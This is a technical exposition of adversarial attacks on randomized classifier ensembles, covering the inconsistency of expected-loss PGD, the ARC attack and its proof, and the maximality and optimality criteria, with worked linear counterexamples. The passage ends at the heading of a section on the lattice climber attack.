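Theorem 4.2 states that expected-loss PGD is inconsistent, and Dbouk and Shanbhag prove it with two members whose weight vectors are opposite. Let w₁ = w and w₂ = −w, let both biases equal some b > 0, and let each member have probability ½. The input is x = 0 with label +1, and the budget is

ε = 2b‖w‖_p / ‖w‖₂²

Both members score b at the clean input, so both classify it correctly and L = 1. The perturbation δ = εw/‖w‖_p has size ε and satisfies wᵀδ = 2b. It raises the first member's score to 3b and lowers the second's to −b, so L falls to ½ and δ is adversarial.

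Now suppose that the attack starts at a perturbation δ₀ with wᵀδ₀ = 0. Both scores are still b, so λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, and the gradient is

−½(λw − λw) = 0

PGD has no direction to move in, so it stays at δ₀ however many steps the evaluator allows. It returns δ₀, at which both members classify the input correctly.

The assumption about the start carries a lot of weight here. Write t for wᵀδ. The expected loss depends on δ only through t:

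E = ½ log(1 + e^(−b−t)) + ½ log(1 + e^(−b+t))

This is a convex function of t, symmetric about t = 0, so its minimum is at zero. The attack is meant to maximize E, but the proof starts it at this minimum. From any start with t ≠ 0, however small, the gradient points away from zero. Because PGD normalizes the gradient, even a tiny slope produces a full-sized step. The attack therefore increases |t| until it exceeds b, at which point one of the members errs.

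For example, let the input be a single number, with f₁(x) = x + 1, f₂(x) = 1 − x and a budget of 2. The expected loss is 0.313 at δ = 0. It reaches its highest value within the budget, 0.681, at δ = 2 and δ = −2, where one member errs. An attack that starts at δ = 0.001 reaches δ = 2, and one that starts at δ = −0.001 reaches δ = −2, so a random start succeeds given enough steps.

Starting at the clean input is still a realistic case, since Dbouk and Shanbhag's main comparisons use expected-loss PGD without a random start. But in their example, the expected loss is highest at adversarial perturbations. An example in which typical starts fail needs an expected loss whose maximum is at a non-adversarial perturbation.

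### A failure from typical starts

Two members with perpendicular weight vectors are enough. Let the input have two entries, and let u₁ and u₂ be the vectors of length 1 at +45° and −45° to the first axis. The members are

fᵢ(x) = uᵢᵀx + 0.9

with probability ½ each. The input is x = 0 with label +1, and the ℓ2 budget is 1. Both members have the score 0.9 at the clean input, so L = 1. Each decision boundary is 0.9 away, within the budget, so the attacker can fool either member by moving straight towards its boundary. Fooling both would take a perturbation with a component of more than 0.9 in each of two perpendicular directions, and therefore a length of more than 1.27. The true value at this input is therefore ½.

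At the clean input, λ₁ and λ₂ both equal 0.289, so the auxiliary weight vector is proportional to u₁ + u₂ and points along the first axis. The attack moves in the opposite direction, (−1, 0). This lowers both scores equally, so λ₁ and λ₂ stay equal and the direction never changes. With steps of a quarter of the budget, both scores fall from 0.9 to 0.723, 0.546, 0.370 and finally 0.193. The attack has then used the whole budget, and both members still classify the input correctly.

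| Perturbation | f₁ | f₂ | Expected loss | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.341 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.601 | 1 |
| −u₁ | −0.100 | 0.900 | 0.543 | ½ |

Each uᵢ has a first entry of 0.707, so moving to (−1, 0) lowers both scores by 0.707, to 0.193, and each member's loss is log(1 + e^(−0.193)) = 0.601. Moving to −u₁ lowers the first score by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The first member's loss is then log(1 + e^(0.1)) = 0.744 and the second's is log(1 + e^(−0.9)) = 0.341, for an average of 0.543. The perturbation (−1, 0), which fools neither member, therefore has a higher expected loss than −u₁, which halves the accuracy.

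The point (−1, 0) is also the maximum of E over the whole budget. E is convex, so its maximum over the disc lies on the edge. A point on the edge has components a along −u₁ and b along −u₂, with a² + b² = 1. At a maximum or minimum along the edge, λ₁/a must equal λ₂/b. Both λ's are positive, so a and b have the same sign. Within the allowed range, λ₁/a falls as a grows, and λ₂/b is the same function of b, so the two ratios can be equal only if a = b. That leaves only the maximum at (−1, 0) and the minimum at (1, 0), so there is no other peak where a run could stop.

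On the edge of the disc, both members classify the input correctly within 19° of (−1, 0). With 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, the attack ends in this stretch from any starting point, so a random start doesn't help.

The failure is more complete in high dimensions. If we add 3,070 entries that neither member uses, the input is as large as a CIFAR-10 image. A random start then has a length close to 1, but its first two entries are typically only about 0.018 in size. The second entry must be at least 0.328 in size to fool either member, and the attack barely increases it. From almost every random start, both members stay correct throughout the run. Expected-loss PGD is therefore inconsistent even when it starts at a random point.

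### Changing the loss

Cross-entropy only partly explains the inconsistency. A member that is right has a cross-entropy below log 2, or 0.693, so an expected loss above 0.693 guarantees that at least one member is wrong. Below that value, the same average can come from two members that are narrowly right, or from one that is wrong and one that is right by a wide margin. In the example, the average never rises above 0.601, so the guarantee never applies.

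*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* proposes a different surrogate, the reverse hinge loss, which the attacker minimizes. For each member, this loss is the larger of y fᵢ(x + δ) and 0, so a member that misclassifies the perturbed input no longer influences the gradient. If the members are linear, the average of their losses is convex, so PGD can get arbitrarily close to its minimum. The paper's Theorem 3 shows that reaching a precision of κ takes on the order of ε²/κ² steps. If some admissible perturbation fools all the members, the minimum is zero and the attacker can find such a perturbation, up to that precision.

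In the 45° example, where no perturbation fools both members, the reverse hinge loss leads to the same mistake. Its average is 0.193 at (−1, 0) and 0.45 at −u₁, so the attacker again prefers the point where both members are right. Any loss that rewards the attacker for lowering a member's score without fooling it can lead to a similar mistake.

A surrogate closer to the error ranks the two perturbations correctly. The ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.1 is zero for every margin above 0.1, so its average is 0 at (−1, 0) and ½ at −u₁. But both margins are 0.9 at the clean input, so the gradient is zero and PGD gets stuck there, as it did with this loss in the earlier example. Cross-entropy has a nonzero gradient at the clean input, but following it leads PGD to the wrong perturbation.

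### Why more steps and restarts do not help

More steps bring the perturbation closer to a maximum of the expected loss. An attack that starts at the successful perturbation −u₁ moves away from it. The first member errs there, so its λ is 0.525, but the second member's λ is still 0.289, which turns the step towards (−1, 0). With steps of a quarter of the budget, the expected loss rises at every step, but after seven steps the first member is right again. An evaluator would report ½ after six steps and 1 at convergence.

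Restarts don't correct this if the evaluator keeps the result with the highest expected loss. In the 45° example, no admissible perturbation that fools a member has an expected loss above 0.591. Once any run gets close to (−1, 0), where the expected loss is 0.601, the evaluator discards every run that fooled a member.

In some cases, restarts make the estimate worse. Take an ensemble with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a single number as input, and the members

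f₁(x) = x + 1 and f₂(x) = 1 − 9x

Let x = 0 have the label +1 and let the budget be 2. The first member errs when δ is below −1 and the second when δ is above 1/9, so no perturbation fools both, and the true value is 0.1. The expected loss is convex with its minimum at δ = 0, so a run with a random start ends at −2 or at 2, depending on the sign of the start:

| δ | f₁ | f₂ | Expected loss | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
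| −2 | −1 | 19 | 1.182 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3 | −17 | 1.744 | 0.9 |

A single run therefore gives 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half, or 0.5 on average. With ten runs, the evaluator keeps δ = 2 unless all ten starts are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the reported value is almost always 0.9. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one improbable member that is confidently wrong can outweigh a probable one that is narrowly wrong.

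Both perturbations in this table are adversarial, so the random-start runs don't violate consistency here. But the example shows that a harder search can give a worse answer. Dbouk and Shanbhag saw a small effect in this direction on a CIFAR-10 ensemble in the ℓ∞ norm. The reported robust accuracy rose from 61.1% without a random start to 62.8% with one and 62.95% with ten restarts.

An evaluator can instead choose among the restarts by L, which is easy to compute at any single point. Extra runs then can never raise the reported figure, but they can lower it only if one of them happens to end at or pass through a better perturbation. Almost no run does so in the high-dimensional version of the 45° example.

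### Averaging the scores

The attacker can also average the members' scores before computing the loss, and maximize l(Σ αᵢfᵢ(x + δ), y). Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call this LOE-PGD, and Dbouk and Shanbhag call it APGD-L. The averaged scores are the output of a traditional, deterministic ensemble with the same members and weights. If the members are linear, this ensemble is a single linear classifier with weight vector Σ αᵢwᵢ, so the auxiliary classifier is the same at every step.

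In the 45° example, the deterministic ensemble has the score 0.707x₁ + 0.9. Its decision boundary is 1.27 away from the input, so it is robust within a budget of 1. The attack ends near (−1, 0) and fails, which is the correct result for the deterministic ensemble. But the evaluator wanted to test the randomized ensemble, which is vulnerable.

With opposite weight vectors, averaging the scores does even worse than averaging the losses. In the example of Theorem 4.2, the averaged score is b for every input, so its gradient is zero everywhere and the attack can't leave its starting point. It succeeds only if that point is already adversarial. For this version of the attack, the published counterexample needs no special assumption about the starting point.

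With two labels, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues write the gradients of both objectives as sums of the members' own loss gradients with positive coefficients. When the attacker averages the losses, the coefficients are the probabilities αᵢ. When the attacker averages the scores, they are αᵢλ_avg/λᵢ, where λᵢ and λ_avg are the probabilities that member i and the averaged classifier assign to the wrong label. Dividing by λᵢ removes the extra weight that cross-entropy gives to members that misclassify the input or are close to doing so.

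The effect of averaging scores or losses also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all of a member's scores by ten changes none of its predictions, so L stays the same at every point. Suppose the first member of the 45° example has its scores multiplied by ten. When the attacker averages the scores, this member dominates the sum, and an attack from the clean input moves almost straight towards its boundary and fools it. When the attacker averages the losses, this member looks so confident that its λ is about 0.0001, and the attack targets the second member instead. Both attacks now succeed, on different members, although the ensemble is no more vulnerable than before.

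Pinot and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they evaluated their ensembles. They recommend averaging the scores in the main text, and they report in the supplement that their PGD attack did so. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, they noticed that averaging the losses worked better on some images, because members can have very different scores. They therefore ran both versions and kept the perturbation with the higher expected error. Dbouk and Shanbhag describe the PGD attack of the 2020 paper as averaging losses, which doesn't match the supplement. Their criticism still applies, because the auxiliary-classifier argument covers both versions and they found little or no difference between the two on trained networks.

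Pinot and colleagues had also taken precautions against a weak attack. They used three random starts, found that 200 steps gave the same accuracy as 100 and that the loss settled by the end of each run, and confirmed that accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew. An attack on the 45° example passes the same checks. From the clean input it reaches (−1, 0) in four steps, and further steps change nothing. At a budget of 1.28 it fools both members. Such checks can reveal that a search has failed to maximize its objective, but this attack successfully maximizes the wrong objective.

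In 2019, *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* noted in its introduction that an attack on the average of several classifiers "may be arbitrarily ineffective". The ensemble with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 is an example. Its averaged score is 0.9(x + 1) + 0.1(1 − 9x), which equals 1 for every x. An attack on this average that starts at the clean input stays there and gives an accuracy of 1, when the true value is 0.1. Expected-loss PGD does the same from that start, because the two terms of its gradient cancel. If the first member has probability α and the second has the score 1 − αx/(1 − α), the terms still cancel and the true value is 1 − α, so the overestimate approaches 1 as α does.

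### How far the members' weaknesses are aligned

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues explain these failures geometrically. Each member has a vulnerability region, the set of admissible perturbations at which it errs. An attack that follows a positive combination of the members' gradients targets all of them at once. This works well if the regions are aligned and a common direction leads into all of them, but if they are poorly aligned, the combined direction may pass between them. In the 45° example, the two regions are small caps at the edge of the disc, around −u₁ and −u₂, and (−1, 0) lies between them.

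With both biases fixed at 0.9 and the budget at 1, this account predicts that whether averaging works depends on the angle between the weight vectors. Below about 52°, the caps overlap and the halfway perturbation fools both members, so expected-loss PGD finds the best possible perturbation. Between 52° and 120°, the halfway perturbation still maximizes the expected loss but fools neither member, so the attack fails completely. The 45° example, where the weight vectors are 90° apart, is near the middle of this range, so the failure doesn't depend on a careful choice of angle.

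The attack works again at larger angles. By 140°, the single peak has split into two, one inside each cap. A run from a random start then fools one member, which is the most any perturbation can achieve. At 180° the weight vectors are opposite, as in the proof of Theorem 4.2, and only a start with wᵀδ = 0 fails. Poor alignment alone therefore does not make the attack fail. The attack does worst at intermediate angles, where no perturbation fools both members but they are similar enough that the expected loss peaks between the caps.

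Gnecco Heredia and colleagues tested two linear classifiers at the same distance from the input, varying the angle between them from 0° to 180°. They compared expected-loss PGD with ARC, which attacks the members one at a time, and found that each did better at some angles.

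## An attack proved consistent for ensembles of linear classifiers

Expected-loss PGD fails on the 45° example because it moves towards both decision boundaries at once and reaches neither. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers) to replace it. ARC deals with one ensemble member at a time. It has one version for linear members, which is proved consistent, and another for neural networks.

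### One pass through the members

The linear version of ARC visits each member once, starting with the most probable. It begins at δ = 0 and keeps a record of v, the expected accuracy at the current perturbation. For each member fᵢ it takes four steps:

1. It computes the distance ζᵢ = |fᵢ(x)| / ‖wᵢ‖_q from the clean input to the member's decision boundary, and the best direction of attack gᵢ, which has p-norm 1. Both come from the formulas for a single linear classifier.
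2. It multiplies gᵢ by a weight β and adds the result to the current perturbation.
3. It rescales the sum so that it uses exactly the whole budget. The candidate is δ̂ = ε(δ + βgᵢ) / ‖δ + βgᵢ‖_p.
4. It runs all the members on x + δ̂. If the expected accuracy there is no higher than v, the candidate replaces δ.

With M members, ARC tests M candidates on M members each, so the cost grows only with the square of the ensemble's size.

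For the first member, β is ε. The current perturbation is still zero at that point, so any positive weight would give the same candidate, εg₁, which is the full step against that member alone. ARC also sets β to ε when ζᵢ ≥ ε, since the member is then out of reach. In all other cases,

β = ε/(ε − ζᵢ) · | y wᵢᵀδ/‖wᵢ‖_q + ζᵢ | + ρ

where ρ is a small positive constant, set to 0.05ε in Dbouk and Shanbhag's implementation.

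### Where the formula for β comes from

The formula gives a weight large enough to fool the member, whatever the current perturbation is. Call the current perturbation u, suppose it has length ε, and drop the index i. Define

a = y wᵀu / ‖w‖_q

This is the distance by which u moves the input away from the member's boundary, and it is negative if u moves the input closer. Adding βg moves the input a distance β towards the boundary, because y wᵀg = −‖w‖_q. The rescaling then multiplies both distances by γ = ε/‖u + βg‖_p, so the candidate moves the input γ(β − a) towards the boundary. If the member classified the clean input correctly, it misclassifies the perturbed input once γ(β − a) exceeds ζ.

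The factor γ itself depends on β, but the triangle inequality limits how small it can be. Since u has length ε and g has length 1, their sum u + βg is no longer than ε + β, so γ is at least ε/(ε + β). The member therefore errs if

ε(β − a)/(ε + β) > ζ

which rearranges to

β > ε(a + ζ)/(ε − ζ)

ARC uses the right-hand side and adds ρ to make the inequality strict.

For a member that classifies the clean input correctly, a + ζ equals y f(x + u)/‖w‖_q. This is the distance from the perturbed input to the boundary, with a negative sign if the member already errs there. (The absolute value in ARC's formula keeps β positive in that case.) So β is this distance multiplied by ε/(ε − ζ), which is close to 1 when the boundary is near the clean input but grows without limit as ζ approaches ε. When ζ is just below ε, the member errs only if the perturbation points almost straight at the boundary, so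 ARC has to discard most of the perturbation it built up against earlier members.

How much the formula overestimates the necessary weight depends on the norm. In the ℓ2 norm, u and g usually point in different directions, so their sum is shorter than ε + β and the formula gives a larger weight than necessary. In the ℓ∞ norm, the sum has length exactly ε + β if at least one entry of u is at its limit and has the same sign as the corresponding entry of g. With thousands of entries, this almost always happens, and the formula then gives the smallest weight that works, apart from ρ.

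### The proof

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove in Theorem 5.1 that ARC is consistent for randomized ensembles of binary linear classifiers. They assume that L(x, y, α) = 1 and that some perturbation δ* within the budget is adversarial. They must then show that ARC also returns an adversarial perturbation, though not necessarily δ*.

Every member classifies x correctly, and L is lower at x + δ*, so at least one member f_m misclassifies x + δ*. By Hölder's inequality, as for a single linear classifier, this is possible only if ζ_m < ε, so f_m is within reach.

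ARC never accepts a candidate that raises expected accuracy, so once v falls below 1, it stays below 1. It is therefore enough to show that v is below 1 after ARC has processed f_m.

Suppose first that ARC visits f_m before any other member. The candidate is εg_m, which moves the input a distance ε towards the boundary. Since ε > ζ_m, f_m misclassifies the input, expected accuracy falls to 1 − α_m or lower, and ARC accepts the candidate.

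Now suppose ARC reaches f_m later. If v is already below 1, the proof is done. Otherwise, the current perturbation has length 0 or ε. If it is zero, the candidate is again εg_m and the previous argument applies. If it has length ε, the formula for β guarantees that f_m errs at the candidate. Expected accuracy there is at most 1 − α_m, which is below the current value of 1, so ARC accepts the candidate, which completes the proof.

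The same argument gives a stronger bound than the theorem states. The formula for β works for every member within reach, including those that ARC visits after v has fallen. Each such member f_m produces a candidate with an expected accuracy of at most 1 − α_m. ARC either accepts this candidate or rejects it because the current perturbation is better, so v is at most 1 − α_m afterwards. If all members classify the clean input correctly, ARC therefore does at least as well as an attack that fools only the most probable member within reach. For the ensemble with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a consistent attack could report 0.9 at an image where the true value is 0.1, but ARC would report 0.1 if the members are linear.

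These guarantees do not depend on the order in which ARC visits the members, and a simpler attack could match them. An attacker could try the full step against each member separately and keep the step that gives the lowest L. This attack would be consistent and satisfy the same bound. ARC carries its perturbation from one member to the next, so it may also fool several members at once, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

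### What goes wrong when a member already errs

The proof uses the condition L = 1 twice. First, the condition means that every member starts on the correct side of its boundary, so ζ is the distance the attacker has to cover. Second, it means that fooling any member lowers expected accuracy, because no member can switch from wrong to right and offset the drop.

Without this condition, ARC can miss an adversarial perturbation even with two linear members. Suppose their weight vectors u₁ and u₂ have length 1 and are 120° apart, their biases are −0.1 and 0.9, and each member has probability ½. The input x = 0 has label +1, and the ℓ2 budget is 1. The first member misclassifies x and the second classifies it correctly, so L = ½. The attacker can reduce L to 0 by moving x 0.905 straight towards the second member's decision boundary and 0.42 perpendicular to that, in the direction that lowers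 the first member's score. This perturbation has length 0.998 and leaves both scores just below zero.

ARC begins with −u₁, which makes the first member more wrong and raises the second member's score from 0.9 to 1.4. Then β is 14.05, and the candidate points almost straight at the second boundary. The candidate fools the second member but raises the first member's score to 0.34, so the first member now classifies the input correctly. Expected accuracy is still ½, and it is also ½ if ARC visits the members in the opposite order. This example doesn't contradict Theorem 5.1, because the definition of consistency requires nothing for inputs with L below 1.

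### Whether ARC accepts ties

In the fourth step of Dbouk and Shanbhag's original algorithm, ARC keeps a candidate if it does not increase expected accuracy, so it accepts ties. Their pseudocode and text agree on this. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues later wrote that ARC keeps a new perturbation only if it strictly increases the ensemble's error, which does not match the original algorithm.

ARC is consistent whether it accepts or rejects ties, but for different reasons. If it rejected ties and started from L = 1, it would stay at δ = 0 until a candidate fooled some member. Every candidate up to then would be the full step against a single member, and the proof would not need the formula for β. Because the published version accepts ties, it always accepts its first candidate when L = 1, even if that candidate fools no member. For every later member, it then starts from a perturbation that already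 points in another direction, and the proof needs a β large enough to overcome that perturbation.

The rule can change the final value. Consider three equally likely members A, B and C with two-dimensional inputs and an ℓ2 budget of 1. The best attack directions are 0° for A, 180° for B and 70° for C, and the boundaries are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 away, respectively. One perturbation can fool both A and C, but no perturbation within the budget can fool B together with either of them, so the true value is ⅓.

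| Order of visits | Ties accepted | Ties rejected |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| A, B, C | ⅔ | ⅓ |

In the order B, A, C, accepting ties lets ARC switch from fooling B to fooling A, and it can then fool C as well. Accepting ties in the order A, B, C makes it switch from A to B, and it can no longer fool two members at once. Neither accepting nor rejecting ties is better in general. When the members have equal probabilities, as here, sorting by probability doesn't determine the order, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice.

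The published rules also do not properly handle two borderline cases. If an input with label +1 lies exactly ε from a member's boundary, the full step against that member fools it, because a score of zero counts as a prediction of −1. But ARC treats the member as out of reach, sets β to ε and mixes gᵢ with the current perturbation, so the candidate usually stops short of the boundary. The theorem needs an exception for this case. In the second case, the current perturbation is exactly −εgᵢ for a member out of reach. The sum in step 2 is then zero and ARC cannot rescale it, so a program has to skip that member. Both cases require exact equalities, which are very unlikely with real data.

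### ARC on the earlier examples

In the 45° example, both boundaries are 0.9 from the clean input and the ℓ2 budget is 1. With ρ = 0.05, ARC proceeds as follows:

| Member visited | β | Candidate | f₁ | f₂ | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 1 |
| f₁ | 1 | −u₁ | −0.100 | 0.900 | ½ |
| f₂ | 9.05 | −0.110u₁ − 0.994u₂ | 0.790 | −0.094 | ½ |

The first step sets the perturbation to −u₁, which fools f₁ and halves the expected accuracy. This perturbation is perpendicular to u₂, so the input's distance to the second boundary is still 0.9. The multiplier is therefore 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and β is 10 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 9.05. Rescaling divides the sum −u₁ − 9.05u₂ by its length, 9.105. This leaves only 0.110 of the movement towards the first boundary, so f₁ classifies the input correctly again, while f₂ misclassifies it.

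Expected accuracy stays at ½, so ARC accepts the candidate as a tie. ARC returns a perturbation that fools f₂, whereas the strict rule would have kept −u₁. Both perturbations are optimal because no admissible perturbation fools both members. The second weight is much larger than necessary, since any β above 2.07 would have fooled f₂.

ARC rejects a candidate in the earlier example, where f₁(x) = x + 1 has probability 0.9, f₂(x) = 1 − 9x has probability 0.1, and the budget is 2. ARC visits f₁ first and moves to δ = −2, where L is 0.1. For f₂, it computes β = 2.34 and obtains the candidate δ = 2. This candidate fools f₂, but f₁ would classify correctly again and L would rise to 0.9, so ARC rejects it. ARC therefore reports the true value of 0.1, unlike expected-loss PGD with restarts.

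### The version for neural networks

A neural network has no weight vector from which to read off the distance to its decision boundary. ARC estimates this distance by approximating the network with a linear function around the current point. Suppose a member with C labels currently predicts label m. For every other label j, ARC computes the lead hⱼ, which is the score for m minus the score for j, and the gradient w̃ⱼ of this lead with respect to the input. If the lead really changed at the rate w̃ⱼ everywhere, label j would overtake m at a distance of

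ζⱼ = |hⱼ| / ‖w̃ⱼ‖_q

ARC takes the label with the smallest ζⱼ and uses that distance and the corresponding direction as it would for a linear member.

The approximation is reliable only near the point where ARC computes it, so the network version works in rounds. In each round, it builds a local perturbation of size η, the step size, by visiting each member in turn. The formula for β is the same, with η in place of ε. ARC adds the local perturbation to the overall one, projects the sum back into the budget, and checks that L has not risen. The next round approximates the networks again at the new point.

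Dbouk and Shanbhag run 20 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. For the ℓ2 norm, their step size is a quarter of the budget, the same as for PGD. For the ℓ∞ norm, they found that a step size of η = ε works best, and the commands in their published code use 8/255 for ARC and 2/255 for PGD. A single step that large can cross the whole budget, well beyond the region where a linear approximation is likely to be accurate. The check on L prevents a bad approximation from making the result worse, but it doesn't provide a better direction.

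The network version also differs in how it treats members that already misclassify the input. The linear version always pushes a member away from the correct label, whereas the network version pushes it toward the nearest boundary of whatever label it currently predicts. If that label is already wrong, the label across the boundary may be the correct one, so ARC can propose a step that makes the member correct again. ARC rejects the step if L would rise, but accepts it if fooling another member makes up for the one it loses.

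Datasets with many labels make the search for the nearest boundary expensive, because each label requires its own gradient. Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore search only the G labels whose scores come closest to that of the predicted label. They measured the effect on two ensembles trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, with all 10,000 test images on a single graphics card:

| Labels searched (G) | Minutes | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ |
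|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.06 | 29.79% | 18.59% |
| 4 | 3.56 | 28.92% | 17.45% |
| 10 | 6.44 | 28.88% | 17.32% |
| 99 | 49.91 | 28.88% | 17.32% |

They chose G = 4, which is 14 times faster than the full search. They describe its result as the same as the full search's, although it is 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points higher. With G = 10 there is no difference, and the search takes about an eighth of the full running time.

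### Why the proof does not extend to networks

Part of the proof carries over to linear classifiers with more than two labels, provided that ARC moves toward the boundary nearest to the clean input. This guarantee fails if ARC searches only a few labels, because the label with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. For example, if one label's score trails the top score by 1 and its gradient has norm 1, its boundary is 1 away. Another label may trail by 2 but have a gradient of norm 4, which puts its boundary 0.5 away.

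For networks, the distances and directions are only estimates, and they can be completely wrong. Suppose a network with a single number as input has two labels, and its lead for the correct label after a perturbation δ is

0.5 − 0.1δ − 10 · max(0, −δ − 0.8)

With a budget of 1, δ can range from −1 to 1. The lead is positive, and the network is right, from δ = 1 down to about −0.86. Below that the network errs, and at δ = −1 the lead is −1.4. ARC misses this error because the lead at the clean input falls slowly to the right, so ARC moves right, reaches δ = 1 and stays there with a lead of 0.4. More rounds change nothing, and repeated runs give the same result because ARC always starts at δ = 0. ARC is therefore inconsistent for neural networks, even for an ensemble with one member. PGD with a random start finds the error here whenever it starts below −0.8, which happens once in ten runs on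 average.

The published network version also loses the guarantee for linear members if it runs for only one round. In the linear version, ζ is the distance from the clean input to the boundary, and the formula adjusts it for the current perturbation to get the remaining distance. The network version measures ζ from the already perturbed input, so the formula counts the perturbation twice. Suppose the budget and the step size are both 1 in the ℓ2 norm, the first member's boundary is 1.5 away and the second's is 0.6 away, and the two directions of attack have an inner product of 0.3. The step against the first member fools neither member, but it brings the input to within 0.3 of the second boundary. The network version then subtracts another 0.3, giving β = 0.05, whereas the linear formula would give 0.80. The new candidate moves the input only 0.34 towards the second boundary, and both members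 still classify it correctly. Later rounds may find a perturbation that works, but the proof does not cover them.

Restricting pixels to their valid range can break the guarantee even for an ensemble with one linear member. With one member, ARC is just the full step, which can fail in the ℓ2 norm once it is clipped to that range.

For networks, ARC is a stronger search but has no guarantee. Dbouk and Shanbhag acknowledge this in their 2023 paper. Their method for choosing the members' probabilities is optimal only with a perfect attack, which they note "may not always exist", so they use ARC instead because it works well in practice.

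The same paper shows that the original ARC could be made stronger. When the members are equally likely, a fixed order can arbitrarily favour some of them, so Dbouk and Shanbhag tried visiting them in random order. This lowered the reported robust accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points on all nine ensembles of CIFAR-10 networks they tested.

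## Stronger requirements than consistency

A consistent attack may stop at a perturbation that fools one member of an ensemble when another perturbation would fool them all. ARC can do this even when the members are linear, the case where it is provably consistent.

### Fooling one member when both are within reach

Lowering both biases in the 45° example from 0.9 to 0.7 gives the members fᵢ(x) = uᵢᵀx + 0.7, each with probability ½. The input x = 0, the label +1 and the ℓ2 budget of 1 stay the same. The perturbation (−1, 0) lowers both scores by 0.707, to −0.007. Both members then misclassify the input, so the true value there is 0.

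ARC begins with the full step −u₁, which fools f₁ and lowers L to ½. The boundary of f₂ is still 0.7 away, so the formula gives β = 0.7/0.3 + 0.05 = 2.38, and the rescaled candidate is −(0.387u₁ + 0.922u₂). This candidate fools f₂, whose score falls to −0.222, but the score of f₁ rises to 0.313, so f₁ classifies correctly again and L is still ½. ARC accepts this tie and reports ½; if it rejected ties, it would stay at −u₁ and also report ½. Any β between 0.98 and 1.02 would have fooled both members, but ARC's formula for β is designed to ensure that f₂ is fooled and doesn't account for the effect on f₁.

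Expected-loss PGD, which failed completely with biases of 0.9, succeeds here. From the clean input it moves straight toward (−1, 0) in steps of a quarter of the budget, and the fourth step takes both scores below zero. On the edge of the disc, both members err only within 0.6° of (−1, 0), and a run that starts at −u₁ needs just over 30 steps to reach that region.

Neither attack is better in general, as Gnecco Heredia and colleagues found by varying the angle between two linear classifiers. With biases of 0.7, and with PGD starting at the clean input, the values of L are:

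| Angle between weight vectors | Best possible | ARC | Expected-loss PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 74° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 74° to 91° | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| above 91° | ½ | ½ | 1 |

With more members, a consistent attack can fall much further short. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* reports an experiment in which the true value is known. Its five linear classifiers distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. During training, each had a random 75% of the pixels blanked out, so they rely on largely different pixels. The test used 100 images that all five classify correctly, an ℓ2 budget of 2.3 and equal probabilities:

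| Attack | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attack on a single member, best of the five | 80% |
| Attack on the averaged classifier | 33.8% |
| Best possible perturbation | 12.8% |

An accuracy of 80% with five members suggests that the single-member attack fooled exactly one member on each image. If so, it met the requirement for consistency on all 100 images and still overstated robustness by 67 percentage points. The attack on the averaged classifier is inconsistent but overstated robustness by only 21 points.

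### Effectiveness, maximality and optimality

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe the attacker's options by the sets of members that a single perturbation can fool. A set of members is jointly vulnerable if their vulnerability regions (where each member errs) share at least one point. They order these sets by inclusion, with the empty set at the bottom, and call the result the adversarial lattice. Moving up the lattice means fooling an additional member while still fooling all the previous ones. A set is maximal if no admissible perturbation fools all its members and one more.

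(Their formula for the common region actually keeps only the points that fool exactly the members of the set and no others. Their main proof needs points that fool at least those members, which is the reading used here. The maximal sets are the same either way.)

One of their examples has four members and three maximal sets: {f₁, f₂, f₃}, {f₁, f₄} and {f₃, f₄}. Which of them is best for the attacker depends on the probabilities:

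| Members fooled | L with equal probabilities | L with 0.15, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| f₂ | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| f₁, f₂, f₃ | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| f₁, f₄ | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| f₃, f₄ | 0.50 | 0.30 |

They then define three properties, each of which must hold for every finite ensemble and every labelled input:

- An attack is effective if it finds a perturbation that increases the ensemble's expected error whenever one exists.
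- An attack is maximal if it finds a perturbation that fools a maximal set of members.
- An attack is optimal if it finds a perturbation with the highest possible expected error, which means the lowest possible L.

In the four-member example, an effective attack may fool only f₂. A maximal attack must fool all the members of one of the three larger sets, and an optimal attack must fool the set that gives the lowest L. An optimal attack is always maximal, because every member has a positive probability and fooling one more would lower L further. If L = 1 at the clean input, a maximal attack is also consistent, since a maximal set is empty only when no member is vulnerable.

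Gnecco Heredia and colleagues introduce effectiveness as a new name for consistency, but their definition is stricter because it omits the condition L = 1. ARC is consistent for binary linear members but not effective. In the 120° example from the previous section, one member was already wrong on the clean input, and ARC left L at ½ although 0 was possible.

They also write that maximality provides effectiveness "for free". That holds when L = 1, but not always when some members already err. Suppose the input is a single number with a budget of 1, and four linear members err under these conditions:

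| Member | Probability | Errs when |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | δ < 0.1 |
| B | 0.25 | δ < 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | δ > 0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | δ < −0.5 |

At δ = 0, A and B are wrong and L is 0.5. Moving to δ = −1 also fools D and lowers L to 0.4. But {C} is also a maximal set, and an attack that moves to δ = 1 to fool C leaves A, B and D correct and raises L to 0.6.

With binary linear members, expected-loss PGD has none of the three properties. ARC is consistent but not maximal, as the example with biases of 0.7 shows.

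### The lattice climber attack

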